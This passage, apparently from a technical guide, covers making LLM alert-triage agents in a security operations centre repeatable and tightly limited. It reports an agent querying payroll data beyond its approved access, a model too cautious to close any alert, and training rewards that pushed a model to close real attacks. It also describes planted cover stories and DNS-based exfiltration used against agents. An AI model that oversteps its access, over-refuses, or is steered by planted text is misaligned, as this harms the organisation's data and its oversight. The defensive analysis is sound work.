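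Pinning means requesting a dated version of a model instead of a name that always points to the latest one. If the provider offers fixed versions, pinning prevents silent replacement, but it doesn't address the effects of batching. Providers also retire old versions, so the SOC will eventually have to repeat its tests on the provider's schedule. The access route needs pinning as well. In the medical device study, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave identical outputs through the Gemini API, but about half of its outputs changed through a second route, Agent Platform.

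#### Self-hosting with batch-invariant computation

A SOC that runs the model on its own server can remove the batch effect by using batch-invariant kernels. These split and order their sums the same way at every batch size, so other requests no longer affect the result. Thinking Machines released a set of them with He's post. They run more slowly because they can't use the best split for each batch.

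LMSYS built these kernels into SGLang, another open-source serving program, and cut the average slowdown to 34%, from the 61.5% that Thinking Machines had reported (*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). In one of its tests, 50 trials with prompts of varying length produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. At the time, deterministic mode did not support mixture-of-experts models.

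Later work found that the slowdown and the guarantee of determinism both depend on the setup. When one request in a batch needs determinism, the whole batch has to use the slower kernels, which *LLM-42* (2026) found reduced throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the work to a repeatable shape, so it can keep most of the faster kernels.

Qin and colleagues tested whether the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang produce logits that are identical to the last bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of four configurations matched in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test, including the batch test. Their own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it runs slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. Most such mismatches would never change a verdict, but a SOC shouldn't assume that a mode labelled "deterministic" works for its model.

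Speed is a smaller problem for triage than these papers suggest. Canale's local model took about a third of a second per alert on one GPU, so 30,000 alerts processed one at a time would take under three hours. Processing alerts this way, without reusing stored results, should remove most of the variation without any special kernels. Hardware cost is a bigger problem. Canale estimates $190 for a reserved GPU over two days, against $2 for Gemini 4 at about 80 calls a day. Self-hosting also limits the SOC to models whose weights it can obtain.

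#### Storing verdicts

Ordinary software can compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of the complete input and store it with the verdict. If the same input arrives again, the software returns the stored verdict without calling the model. This takes almost no compute and ensures that exact repeats always get the same verdict.

Exact repeats are rare in a SOC, however, because every alert has its own timestamp and identifier. The team has to decide which fields to leave out of the hash, and a careless choice merges alerts that deserve different verdicts. For example, if the hash leaves out the time of day, otherwise identical logins at noon and 3 a.m. get the same verdict. Storing verdicts also preserves mistakes. If the first verdict on the workstation's beacon was a wrong "benign", every later beacon gets it too. Stored verdicts need an expiry date, and the team should discard them when the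 model, the instructions or the intelligence on an address changes.

#### Taking a majority vote

The agent can also run each alert several times and take the most common verdict. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of models as safety judges, recommends repeating and averaging runs for judges that are not consistent at temperature 0. If a model calls an alert malicious on 90% of runs, two single runs would agree 82% of the time, and two five-run majorities would agree 98% of the time. If the model is evenly split, both figures fall to 50%. Five runs cost five times as much as one, or about 4.5 cents per alert at the highest price per call that Canale reports.

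*Safer or Luckier?* argues that a judge may change its vote simply because it sees two options as about equally safe. By the same reasoning, a 3–2 split on the workstation alert shows that the agent has no firm basis for closing it, so the SOC can send the alert to an analyst instead of accepting the majority verdict.

### A repeat-run test on 200 alerts

A team can measure its agent's agreement in a few days. The procedure below needs 1,000 model runs.

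1. Choose 200 past alerts whose true cause is known, including real attacks and some that analysts found difficult.
2. Save the complete input for each one, including every search result.
3. Run each input five times with the production settings, over busy and quiet hours and at least two days.
4. Count a missing or unreadable verdict as a separate verdict, because the production software will have to handle it too.

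Suppose the agent only returns "close" or "escalate", and the results are as follows.

| Verdicts over five runs | Alerts | Share of pairs of runs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| All five the same | 184 | 100% |
| Four against one | 12 | 60% |
| Three against two | 4 | 40% |

Of 200 alerts, 184 (92%) got the same verdict in every run, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 95%. Averaged over all alerts, two runs agree 96.4% of the time. The team should report the number of runs with either figure, since only the first falls as runs are added.

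Both figures look better when one verdict dominates. An agent that closes everything scores 100%. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) therefore uses Fleiss' kappa alongside percentage agreement. Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the average pairwise agreement, which is 0.964 here, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the runs drew verdicts at random in the same overall proportions. If 846 of the 1,000 verdicts were "close", Pₑ is 0.846² + 0.154², or 0.739, and κ is 0.86. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

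The 16 unstable alerts are worth reviewing individually, starting with any that were real attacks. The pairwise disagreement rate also gives the noise level for later regression tests. If two runs disagree 3.6% of the time, about seven of 200 verdicts will change on a rerun even when nobody has changed anything. If an engineer edits the instructions and seven verdicts change, that alone doesn't show that the edit had any effect.

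The team should then repeat the test with harmless edits, such as a new ticket number, timestamps shifted by a minute, or log lines from the same second in a different order. A deterministic server guarantees the same output only for the same input, and a changed ticket number can flip a near-tie as easily as a rounding error can. Since real alerts are almost never identical, this version is a better check of whether the agent gives equivalent alerts the same verdict.

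### Repeatable and wrong

In Canale's test, the Flash-Lite model repeated all 169 of its verdicts, but it also closed 31 of the 59 scored alerts that showed it a real attack. Greedy decoding returns a model's top choice without checking whether that choice is right.

Repeatability can make a wrong verdict more harmful. Suppose an attack raises five alerts with the same evidence, and the model closes such an alert on half of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that it closes all five is about 3%, so an analyst will almost certainly see at least one. A deterministic version of the model would close all five if its fixed verdict were "benign". Repeatability also helps attackers, because a false explanation in a log field that gets one alert closed will work again on an identical alert.

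This is a reason to send close calls to analysts rather than keep the agent random. A random agent would catch that attack, but it would also close some alerts by chance that it normally escalates, and nobody could reproduce those errors afterwards. When an analyst finds an alert that a repeatable agent wrongly closed, an engineer can reproduce the error, correct the instructions and confirm that the correction changed the verdict.

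## Limiting which alerts the model may close

An engineer can correct a wrong closure only after someone finds it, so a SOC also needs limits that apply before the agent closes an alert. The usual tool is a policy gate, ordinary software outside the model that applies fixed rules to each verdict and either closes the alert or sends it to an analyst. The gate works only if every verdict is in a format it can read.

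### The form of a verdict

Canale's triage system asks the model for one JSON object with four fields: a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, the identifiers of the events behind the verdict, and a short summary. The verdict must be "malicious", "benign" or "needs_review". The models in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* choose from a similar list, with "uncertain" in place of "needs_review" and a fourth label that starts another round of searches.

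Without a label for doubtful cases, the model has to guess. In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) had eight models classify 178 alerts from a lab network as either true or false positives. Several models caught most of the attacks. However, a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier much older than language models, had the best F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are right. Rieger and colleagues did not try a third label, so it is unclear how many errors were forced guesses.

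Asking for a format in the instructions does not ensure that the model follows it. Constrained decoding does, by enforcing a schema, which is a formal description of the allowed fields and values:

1. Before each token, software works out which tokens could continue a valid answer.
2. It sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax formula gives them a probability of zero.
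3. The next token then comes from those that remain, by sampling or greedy decoding as usual.

Once the model reaches the verdict field, it can only write one of the three labels.

The masking also raises the probabilities of the labels that remain. Suppose that, without masking, the model assigns a probability of 60% to "inconclusive", 25% to "benign" and 15% to "malicious". If the schema allows only the last two, their probabilities rise to 62.5% and 37.5%, and greedy decoding returns "benign" even though "inconclusive" was the most probable label. The schema should therefore include a label for doubt, and the instructions should name it.

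A schema controls the form of a verdict but not whether it is correct. It accepts "benign" even if the accounts workstation carries malware. The form can also fail if the answer reaches its length limit before it is complete. When Canale allowed a small model 320 tokens per answer, the model ran out on 62% of the alerts because it listed every event it had seen. The gate should treat a missing or broken verdict as "needs_review".

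The gate can use the event identifiers to check that each cited event exists, was in the model's input, and concerns the right machine. A schema could instead allow only identifiers from the current alert, but that would hide invented ones, which are a useful sign that something has gone wrong.

Valid citations are weak evidence of a correct verdict. In Canale's tests, neither Gemini model cited an event that was missing from its input, yet both closed many attack alerts. In two versions of a small model that Canale trained for triage, 99% of the citations pointed to the attack's own events, but the models still closed 27% and 16% of the attack alerts. The order of the fields may also matter, because Canale's format puts the verdict first. Unless the model reasons before it answers, it selects the evidence after giving the verdict.

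### When closing costs less than a review

Let p be the probability that an alert belongs to a real attack, R the cost of a review and M the cost of a missed attack. Closing the alert costs M if it was an attack and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost is pM. Sending it to an analyst costs R in both cases, assuming the analyst recognises the attack. Closing is cheaper when pM < R, or

p < R / M

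If a review costs $20 and an intrusion costs $200,000, the agent should close an alert only if the chance of an attack is below one in 10,000. The table shows the expected cost of closing an alert if the model's stated confidence that the alert is benign were exactly right.

| Stated confidence in "benign" | Chance of an attack | Expected cost of closing | Cost of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | $20,000 | $20 |
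| 0.99 | 1% | $2,000 | $20 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | $200 | $20 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | $20 | $20 |

At a confidence of 0.9, closing costs a thousand times as much as a review.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a slightly different threshold, R / (R + M), because they count a review as a cost only when the alert turns out to be harmless. With these figures the difference is negligible. They tested the threshold on two conventional classifiers, not on language models, and assumed that a missed attack costs only ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9%. Their additional safety rule escalates any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, but the 9% threshold already escalates those alerts.

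The threshold can be higher for two reasons. First, analysts also miss attacks. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate incidents, puts the detection rate of tier-2 analysts under time pressure at 85 to 90%. At 85%, the threshold rises only from 0.01% to about 0.012%. Second, one attack may raise several alerts, which can have a larger effect. If there is only a 10% chance that the agent would close all the others, the expected loss from closing this one falls to a tenth, and the threshold rises to 0.1%. This only helps if the other alerts show different evidence, because a repeatable agent that closes one alert will also close identical ones.

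Most alerts start out unlikely to be attacks, so a threshold of one in 10,000 is less strict than it sounds. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues in a SOC that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Of those, 0.01% were true attacks, which happens to equal the threshold. On a day with 24,000 alerts, reviewing them all would cost $480,000, and so would closing them all.

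The average hides large differences between detection rules. Suppose one in 500 beaconing alerts is real. Closing one unseen would have an expected cost of $400, so the agent's investigation must divide the odds of an attack by about 20 before closing makes sense. How much a closure lowers the odds depends on how the agent treats known cases:

odds after closing = odds before × (share of attack alerts closed / share of harmless alerts closed)

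If an agent closes 95% of harmless alerts and 5% of attack alerts, the odds that an alert is an attack are 19 times lower among closed alerts than among all alerts. This calculation does not use the agent's stated confidence and requires a manageable amount of test data. An agent that closes none of 60 attack alerts probably closes fewer than 5% of similar ones, by the same arithmetic as for the 60 approved blocks. Showing directly that fewer than one in 10,000 closed alerts are attacks would take about 30,000 checked closures with no attacks among them.

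Training rewards also contain a rule for closing alerts, even if nobody intended one. Canale trained a small model by reinforcement learning. The model gained a point for closing a harmless alert and lost a point for closing a real attack. Asking for a review earned half a point if there was an attack and nothing if the alert was harmless. If p is the probability of an attack, the expected reward is 1 − 2p for closing and 0.5p for asking for a review. Closing therefore earns a higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.4, a threshold 4,000 times as high as one in 10,000.

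Before this training, the model closed 36% of the alerts from attack types it had never seen. In Canale's six runs, that figure rose to between 43% and 86%. The reward is a plausible but unproven cause. A fivefold penalty for closing an attack reduced these closures with one random seed and slightly increased them with another.

### Stated confidence

Stated confidence would be more useful if it were calibrated, meaning that nine in ten verdicts given at 0.9 were right. Canale's trained models gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer because every training example did. Canale reports Brier scores for the two Gemini models. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.25, the same as always answering 50%, and Gemini 4 scored 0.18.

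Models are poorly calibrated in other fields too. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself likely to settle. Its estimated chance of success averaged 62%, but it settled about 10%. Models can also be underconfident. In a chart-reading test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), Claude Fable 5 averaged 89.3% confidence and 97.1% accuracy, while Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged 97.8% confidence and 84.3% accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 leading models and found that a more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated.

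A model's internal activity may give a better estimate of whether its answer is right than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of correctness in models' internal activity, but the confidence the models stated was almost unrelated to it. Reading that signal requires access to the model's internals, which hosted services rarely give. Canale suggests computing confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict and calibrating it on alerts with known causes, but has not tested this.

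The gate can still use the model's stated confidence to send low-confidence verdicts to an analyst, as long as it does not accept high confidence as sufficient grounds for closing an alert.

### Fixed rules that limit the model in advance

Canale's study measures this kind of gate in the most detail. It simulates a company with 200 people, 343 managed devices, 23 services and 35 kinds of log. Canale injected 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and engineers using emergency access during an outage. Conventional detectors reduce about 420,000 events a day to 85 alerts, each with a risk score, and the language model receives only those alerts.

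In the first test, the model could close any alert by answering "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7. A stricter version required a confidence of at least 0.9 and a risk score below 0.9. The detectors had found 39 of 73 attacks. An attack counted as lost if the model closed every alert for that attack.

| Setup | False alarms a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
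| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, stricter rule | 7.3 | 11 of 39 (28%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 (31%) |

Without the stricter rule, both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also lost 31 to 44% of the detected attacks. A SOC that tracked only the size of its queue would not notice those losses. Both models could consult staff roles, working hours and device records, and Flash-Lite lost more attacks without them. Crude instructions planted by attackers rarely changed a verdict, but plausible cover stories in fields the attacker controls led both models to close more alerts about real attacks.

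Canale's complete pipeline decides first what the model may close:

- Rare and severe signals go straight to analysts.
- So does any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more, without a call to the model.
- The model may close the remaining alerts only with a confidence of at least 0.9.

Over three simulated two-day periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts whatever the model answered, and the other 25 depended on its verdict. Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. After finalizing the configuration, Canale generated three new periods, in which Gemini 4 missed 4 of 23 such attacks. Over all six periods, it missed about 8% of the attacks that depended on its verdict and under 2% of all the attacks the detectors found.

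The fixed rules account for only part of the improvement, and better detection accounts for more. When Canale let Gemini 4 judge every alert at the original 0.7 threshold, it lost four of the 127 attacks in the first three periods, still far fewer than in the first test. The new pipeline passes risk along to related accounts and machines, so one attack tends to raise several different alerts. With the rules in place, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts in which it was shown attack events, but each of those attacks still had another alert open.

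How well the rules work also depends on the model. One of Canale's small trained models missed 15 of the same 25 attacks because it always stated a confidence of 0.9, which passes a check set at 0.9.

These results come from a simulation with complete logs and 49 attacks a day among 200 people, far more than any real company faces. The detectors also found only 14 of 81 attacks of types that Canale had added after tuning the detection rules, and limits on closing alerts don't help with attacks that never raise one.

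### Requiring evidence before closing

Another approach is to require more evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* replayed four days of logs from a public research dataset through a live SIEM to create ALERT-BENCH, a test set of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. Five common agent designs, all running GPT-4.1, investigated each alert. The simplest ran up to three searches and then answered. Of the other four, one searched step by step, one took the majority verdict of three investigations, one reviewed its own verdict, and one wrote and answered questions to check its work.

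The simplest design did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%. The majority vote missed 54.2%, so combining runs did not make the verdicts safer.

The agents' records suggest that the step-by-step design treated an empty search result as a sign that the alert was harmless, when it may only mean that the search covered the wrong hour or machine. This design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. The two designs that checked their own work corrected 41 wrong verdicts but made 211 correct ones wrong. Four of the five designs also retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody checks closed alerts.

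The same paper then describes a sixth design, AIDA, which divides the work:

1. One agent requests searches, and ordinary software runs them and adds the results to a shared record.
2. That agent commits to a proposed verdict and cites its evidence.
3. A second agent, which sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, challenges the proposal.
4. A third agent decides, or orders another round of searches.

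The third agent may close an alert only if it has positive evidence of a harmless cause or has investigated thoroughly enough to justify closing it. A search that returns nothing counts as a gap unless it helps establish a harmless explanation. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0% for the other designs. Attacks made up 18% of all alerts, and only 12 of the alerts AIDA sent to analysts were false alarms, so the extra load was almost entirely attacks that the other designs had missed. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with 1.6 cents for the simplest design.

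The system seems to catch more attacks because of how the first agent gathers and treats evidence, and probably not because of the independent challenge. The third agent overturned 31 proposals, all of them needless escalations of harmless alerts. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent alone caught 50, as many as the full system, though with more false alarms.

AIDA's performance also depends on the model. It did as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, as with GPT-4.1, but with Llama 3.1 8B it caught only 5 of the 54.

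The data behind the headline result is narrow. Two web-server detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, fewer than AIDA did. That filter could only be chosen in hindsight, but it shows how easy the sample was to separate. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts outside the two types of web scanning that dominated the attack, including one of two in which the attacker gained higher privileges. In a second scenario from the same family of datasets, with more varied attacks, it missed one of 20.

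The odds formula puts these results on the same scale, along with those of the agent in *SIR-Bench*.

| Agent | Attack alerts closed | Harmless alerts closed | Closing divides the odds of an attack by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canale, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, first test | 31 of 59 | 45 of 49 | 1.7 |
| Canale, Gemini 4, first test | 21 of 59 | 44 of 49 | 2.5 |
| Simplest of the five designs on ALERT-BENCH | 91 of 225 | 1,021 of 1,022 | 2.5 |
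| Agent in *SIR-Bench* | 14 of 475 | 234 of 319 | 25 |
| AIDA on ALERT-BENCH | 7 of 225 | 1,010 of 1,022 | 32 |

The beaconing alert needed a factor of about 20, which rules out the first three. The other two would qualify if their results carried over to beaconing, but that is doubtful for AIDA because so much of its test was web scanning.

### An agent that closes nothing

An agent can also avoid missing attacks by never closing an alert. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, GPT-5-mini recognised an attack in all 100 runs but also labelled the harmless case "uncertain" in all 100 runs, usually after requesting a second round of searches. As a triage agent, it would have saved the analysts no reviews. With the same instructions, three other models labelled the harmless case benign in 52 to 89% of runs and the attack benign in 0 to 4%.

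The paper argues that an uncertain verdict is better than a wrong closure. For a single alert, the closing rule usually leads to the same choice. But at 24,000 alerts a day, analysts will start to skim and miss attacks themselves if the agent returns every alert to them. A SOC therefore has to track the share of harmless alerts its agent closes as well as the share of attacks it closes.

This study is the narrowest of the three. Each of its 100 runs used one of the same two half-hour samples of logs from one web server, one taken during an attack and one without an attack. The researchers also made up the alert, which said only "Suspicious behaviour". The result shows that a model can be too cautious to be useful, but not how often that happens.

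### A gate for the beaconing alert

A SOC that wants to let the agent close some beaconing alerts by itself could have the gate apply these rules in order:

1. If the machine is on the list of vital systems or the detectors' risk score is high, send the alert to an analyst without calling the model.
2. If the verdict is missing, broken or anything other than "benign", send the alert to an analyst.
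3. If a cited event does not exist or concerns another machine, send the alert to an analyst.
4. Check in software that a program with a valid signature made the connections and that the address belongs to the program's maker. If either check fails, send the alert to an analyst.
5. Otherwise, close the alert.

The fourth rule provides most of the protection. An attacker can write a convincing explanation into a log field, but that does not give the malware a software maker's signature or make the address belong to that company. The model then mostly finds the right program and events, while software checks whether they are enough to close the alert.

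Excluding a known update checker from the detection rule would save model calls, but *The Exclusion Ratchet* notes that narrowing a rule is permanent, whereas triage acts only on the alerts the rule produces. If an attacker later took over the update checker, the gate might still detect a changed signature or address, but with an exclusion no alert would appear.

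## Restricting what the agent can read

The agent has to search the SIEM to find out which program on the accounts workstation contacts the unknown address. This access carries a risk even though a search changes nothing, because security logs contain information an attacker would want, and whatever the agent reads can end up outside the SIEM.

### How reading causes harm

Credentials get into logs by accident. If an employee types a password into the username box, the failed-login record stores it, and an application that logs whole web requests may store the session tokens that keep users logged in. Logs also deliberately include personal data, because an investigator needs to know who did what. *Protecting Privacy in Software Logs* (2024) surveyed 45 industry experts, 86% of whom regarded IP addresses as sensitive, and reports that 80% of software logs contain them.

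An agent can also read records that have nothing to do with its case. Patel (2025), in *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider*, describes a large financial firm whose agent queried HR and payroll data during a phishing investigation while trying to "gather full employee context". Nobody had approved that access, and the firm learned of it from an audit. This trade-press account doesn't report that any data leaked. It also doesn't name the firm, so outsiders can't check it, but the cause it gives, a vague prompt combined with broad access, is ordinary.

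Investigation agents tend to widen their searches by design. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that extend monitoring from an alert to related users, machines and processes, and then fetch more logs. When a file search finds nothing useful, the agent in *SherAgent* (2026) drops the file extension or searches the parent folder.

An agent can leak what it has read in several ways. It may quote a password in its reply, or paste one into a ticket that far more people can open than the original log. If it sends a reputation service a full web address that contains a password-reset code, the service receives a working link to someone's account. With a hosted model, every search result also goes to the model's provider.

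### An identity for the agent and a key for each case

The first measure is to give each agent its own account. If an agent borrows an analyst's account, it can read everything the analyst can, and the SIEM can't distinguish its searches from the analyst's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to give each agent its own cryptographic keys, list it in a trusted registry, and deny access to any agent that isn't listed. *Agyn* (2026), an open-source platform for running agents, issues each agent a certificate when it starts. The certificate identifies the agent during the connection handshake, before any application code runs.

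A separate account can still have too much access. Patel warns that pilot projects often start with permission to read all logs, and that the same account may still be running six months later with nothing removed. It is safer for the account to have no standing access to logs and to receive a key for each case:

1. An alert arrives, and ordinary software opens a case.
2. A credential service issues a key that covers only the records for that case and expires within the hour.
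3. The SIEM, or a gateway in front of it, checks the key on every search.
4. When the case closes, the service revokes the key.

The third step matters because permissions can change while the agent is running. The May guidance warns that if software checks access only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. *Delegation Without Trust* also calls for binding each key to the program that received it, so a thief can't use it elsewhere.

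### Limits by table, field, machine and time

The key needs a precise scope. For the workstation, it might look like this:

```
case:      4127
agent:     triage-agent
expires:   60 minutes after issue, or when the case closes
machine:   ACCT-WS-07
period:    24 hours before the alert to 1 hour after it
tables:
  connections:  time, machine, program, signer, destination, bytes
  dns_lookups:  time, machine, name, answer
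  staff:        role, team, usual_hours, on_call
                (owner of ACCT-WS-07 only)
max_rows:  500
```

The period applies to the two log tables. The agent fills in a form with the table, fields, machine and times instead of writing its own query. The gateway compares each value with the permission before it builds the query.

| Query | Table and fields | Machine | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
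| All connections from ACCT-WS-07 to the unknown address in the day before the alert | Pass | Pass | Pass | 144 records, one every ten minutes |
| Role and usual hours of the workstation's owner | Pass | Pass | Not needed | Accounts clerk, 9 to 5 |
| All machines that contacted the unknown address that day | Pass | Fail | Pass | Refused |

The third query is sensible, because an address that 300 machines contact may well belong to common software. The permission still blocks the query, because it would return records about everyone in the organisation who uses the address. A payroll query would fail sooner, since no payroll table is on the list.

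Requests with fixed fields are easier to check than free text. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, one of the search tools takes a rule, a machine and a time window. The model in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* can choose from four prepared queries, but it can also complete a free-form database query. A free-form query can combine several tables, so a gateway would have to parse it fully to determine which data it reads.

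Some SIEMs can restrict which rows an account can read. *Microsoft Sentinel is now supported in Unified RBAC with row-level access* (tomasbeerthuis, 2026) announced a public preview of this for Microsoft's SIEM in March. According to Microsoft's documentation, an administrator writes a rule that tags rows as they arrive, for example by office location, and then assigns an account to a tag. The tags suit lasting divisions such as regions better than single cases, because an organisation can have only 100 tags and they never apply to data that arrived before the rule. The feature doesn't cover the tables from Microsoft's Defender XDR products, which a triage agent would often need. Permissions add up, so an account with one narrow role and one broad role has the broad access.

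Row limits can also mislead an agent. An account with a tag searches only the rows it may see, so a search for a hidden machine can come back empty. Some agents take an empty result as a sign that an alert is harmless, so the gateway should return an explicit refusal instead. The test system in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* records an error for a rejected query and an empty result for a search with no matches.

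### Redaction before text reaches an outside model

Even a permitted record may contain data that the model's provider does not need. Software between the SIEM and the model can delete secrets and replace names. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, recommend stripping authorisation headers, cookies, secrets in queries, and signed web addresses, which grant access to anyone who has them, from an agent's logs. The software can remove the same items from the model's input, which also reduces how much sensitive data accumulates in the agent's logs.

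Usernames and internal addresses need different treatment because the agent has to connect records about the same person or machine. The software can replace each one with a stand-in, such as "user-1", that stays the same throughout the case. The table linking stand-ins to real names and addresses stays inside the organisation, and the software uses it to restore the originals when it writes the ticket. Stand-ins should be random, because a plain hash of an IPv4 address offers little protection. There are only about 4.3 billion such addresses, so anyone can hash them all and compare the results.

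Redaction software that searches for known patterns will miss a secret in an unfamiliar format, and *Protecting Privacy in Software Logs* warns that several harmless-looking fields can identify someone in combination. Redaction can also remove evidence. If an attacker creates an account called "adm1n" to pass for "admin", and the software replaces that name with "user-4", the model can't notice the trick.

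A team that can't accept either risk can run the model on its own hardware. Canale's small local model, after a second pass over its training alerts, missed no more attacks than Gemini 4 over three simulated periods, but it left 10.2 false alarms a day, compared with 5.8 for Gemini 4. A local model's replies and tickets could still leak data.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

A credential proxy lets the agent use the SIEM and other services without holding their keys. The agent sends a request that names a service but contains no key. The proxy, which runs outside the agent's environment, checks the destination, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the response. Because the agent never has the key, planted text can't make the agent reveal it. Clinton says that Anthropic uses such a proxy for remote sessions of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. *Agyn* instead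 puts each key in the container that runs the tool, separate from the process that drives the model.

Kenney and colleagues tested the proxy that their own company, Corvic AI, sells. They ran 16 checks from inside the agent's environment, and all gave the expected result. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded, although the code that made it contained no key. The researchers found no key in the environment settings, in 12 likely file locations, or in the responses from three outside services that send back whatever they receive. They did not test redirects, which could carry a key to another site. One connection failed because the proxy put the key in a header, while the service required it in the query.

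The checks show that the key stayed out of the places tested, but not that the agent will use its access well. An agent that can't see a key can still use the proxy to request anything the key allows, so a key to the whole SIEM remains dangerous. Kenney and colleagues rate the risk from an over-privileged connection at 20 out of 25 without the proxy and 15 with it, by their own judgement.

### A fixed list of network destinations

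If planted text takes over the agent, the attacker still has to get the data out. Clinton calls a fixed list of allowed destinations the strongest control against prompt injection. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that the agent can't reconfigure, and the proxy blocks any destination that isn't on the list. For the triage agent, the list might contain the SIEM gateway, the ticket system, the model's provider and one reputation service.

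Clinton argues that the attacker then has nowhere to receive the data. This holds only if the attacker can't read anything sent to a listed destination. It would fail if a ticket system emailed updates to outside contractors. It would also fail if a lookup tool resolved domain names, because the agent could put a stolen password at the front of a domain that the attacker owns, and the lookup would deliver it to the attacker's server. The tool should therefore accept only names and addresses that ordinary software has copied from the case's records, and pass them to the reputation service without resolving them. An attacker who can make the workstation look up chosen names can still partly influence what the agent sends, but can't insert what the agent has learned elsewhere.

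### One security context for every component

A permission that covers only SIEM searches leaves gaps, because an agent may also read documents, old reports and its own stored memory. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a runtime design for financial SOCs that applies one permission to all of these sources. A runtime is the software that runs the agent and connects it to its tools.

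When an alert or a request arrives, the runtime creates a record called a Security Context. It lists the organisation, user and role, the data and tools that the agent may use, the highest classification it may see, and an expiry time. Nothing can change the record while the job runs, and a helper agent can receive a narrower version but never a broader one. The runtime checks the record at eight points, including document searches, tool calls, memory and the screen that shows results to a user. If the record is missing, the runtime denies access.

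Each denial goes into an append-only log, along with the rule the request broke. Such a log would have helped the firm in Patel's account, where the payroll query apparently succeeded without anyone noticing. A denied payroll request from a triage agent would be an early sign of a bad prompt or an attack. The design also loads a description of the organisation into the model's prompt, but nothing in that description can grant a permission.

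Fatouros and colleagues had not tested the design when they published. They plan to run a test suite in which the runtime must deny and log every out-of-scope request. The record has no separate entries for machines or for the period that a search may cover, so a SOC would have to add them to get limits as narrow as those for the workstation. Fatouros and colleagues acknowledge that text planted in permitted records needs other defences.

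### What the agent loses

Tight limits can hide the facts that distinguish an attack from normal work. In Canale's first test, Flash-Lite's recall fell from 0.30 to 0.21 at equal false positives when it lost access to the identity tables (roles, teams, usual hours, on-call status and devices). Recall here is the share of all attacks that still reached an analyst, so about seven more of the 73 attacks were missed. This is one run of one small model, but a plausible explanation is that the model could no longer check, for example, whether a person logging in to production at 3 a.m. was on call.

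Only a few facts about staff were useful, and salary was not among them. A SOC can therefore give its agent "employee context" as a short record of those facts, without giving it access to the HR system.

Canale also compared models that received a prepared set of evidence, the tightest read limit, with agents that could look up any person, machine or service. With Flash-Lite, free lookup raised recall from 0.30 to 0.47, but false alarms rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day. With Gemini 4, the stronger model, false alarms rose from 3.3 to 9.3 a day and recall only from 0.37 to 0.41, so limiting it to prepared evidence reduced recall only slightly.

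Predicting what each task needs is harder when the tasks vary. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small classifier to predict permissions from written task descriptions at an invented company. Limits by department removed 27.9% of the permissions that agents would otherwise hold, weighted by risk, and adding limits by task raised this to 84.4%. But 21% of test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, more than twice the 10% that Noyan set as the maximum for practical use. The 84.4% reduction includes those wrongly removed permissions.

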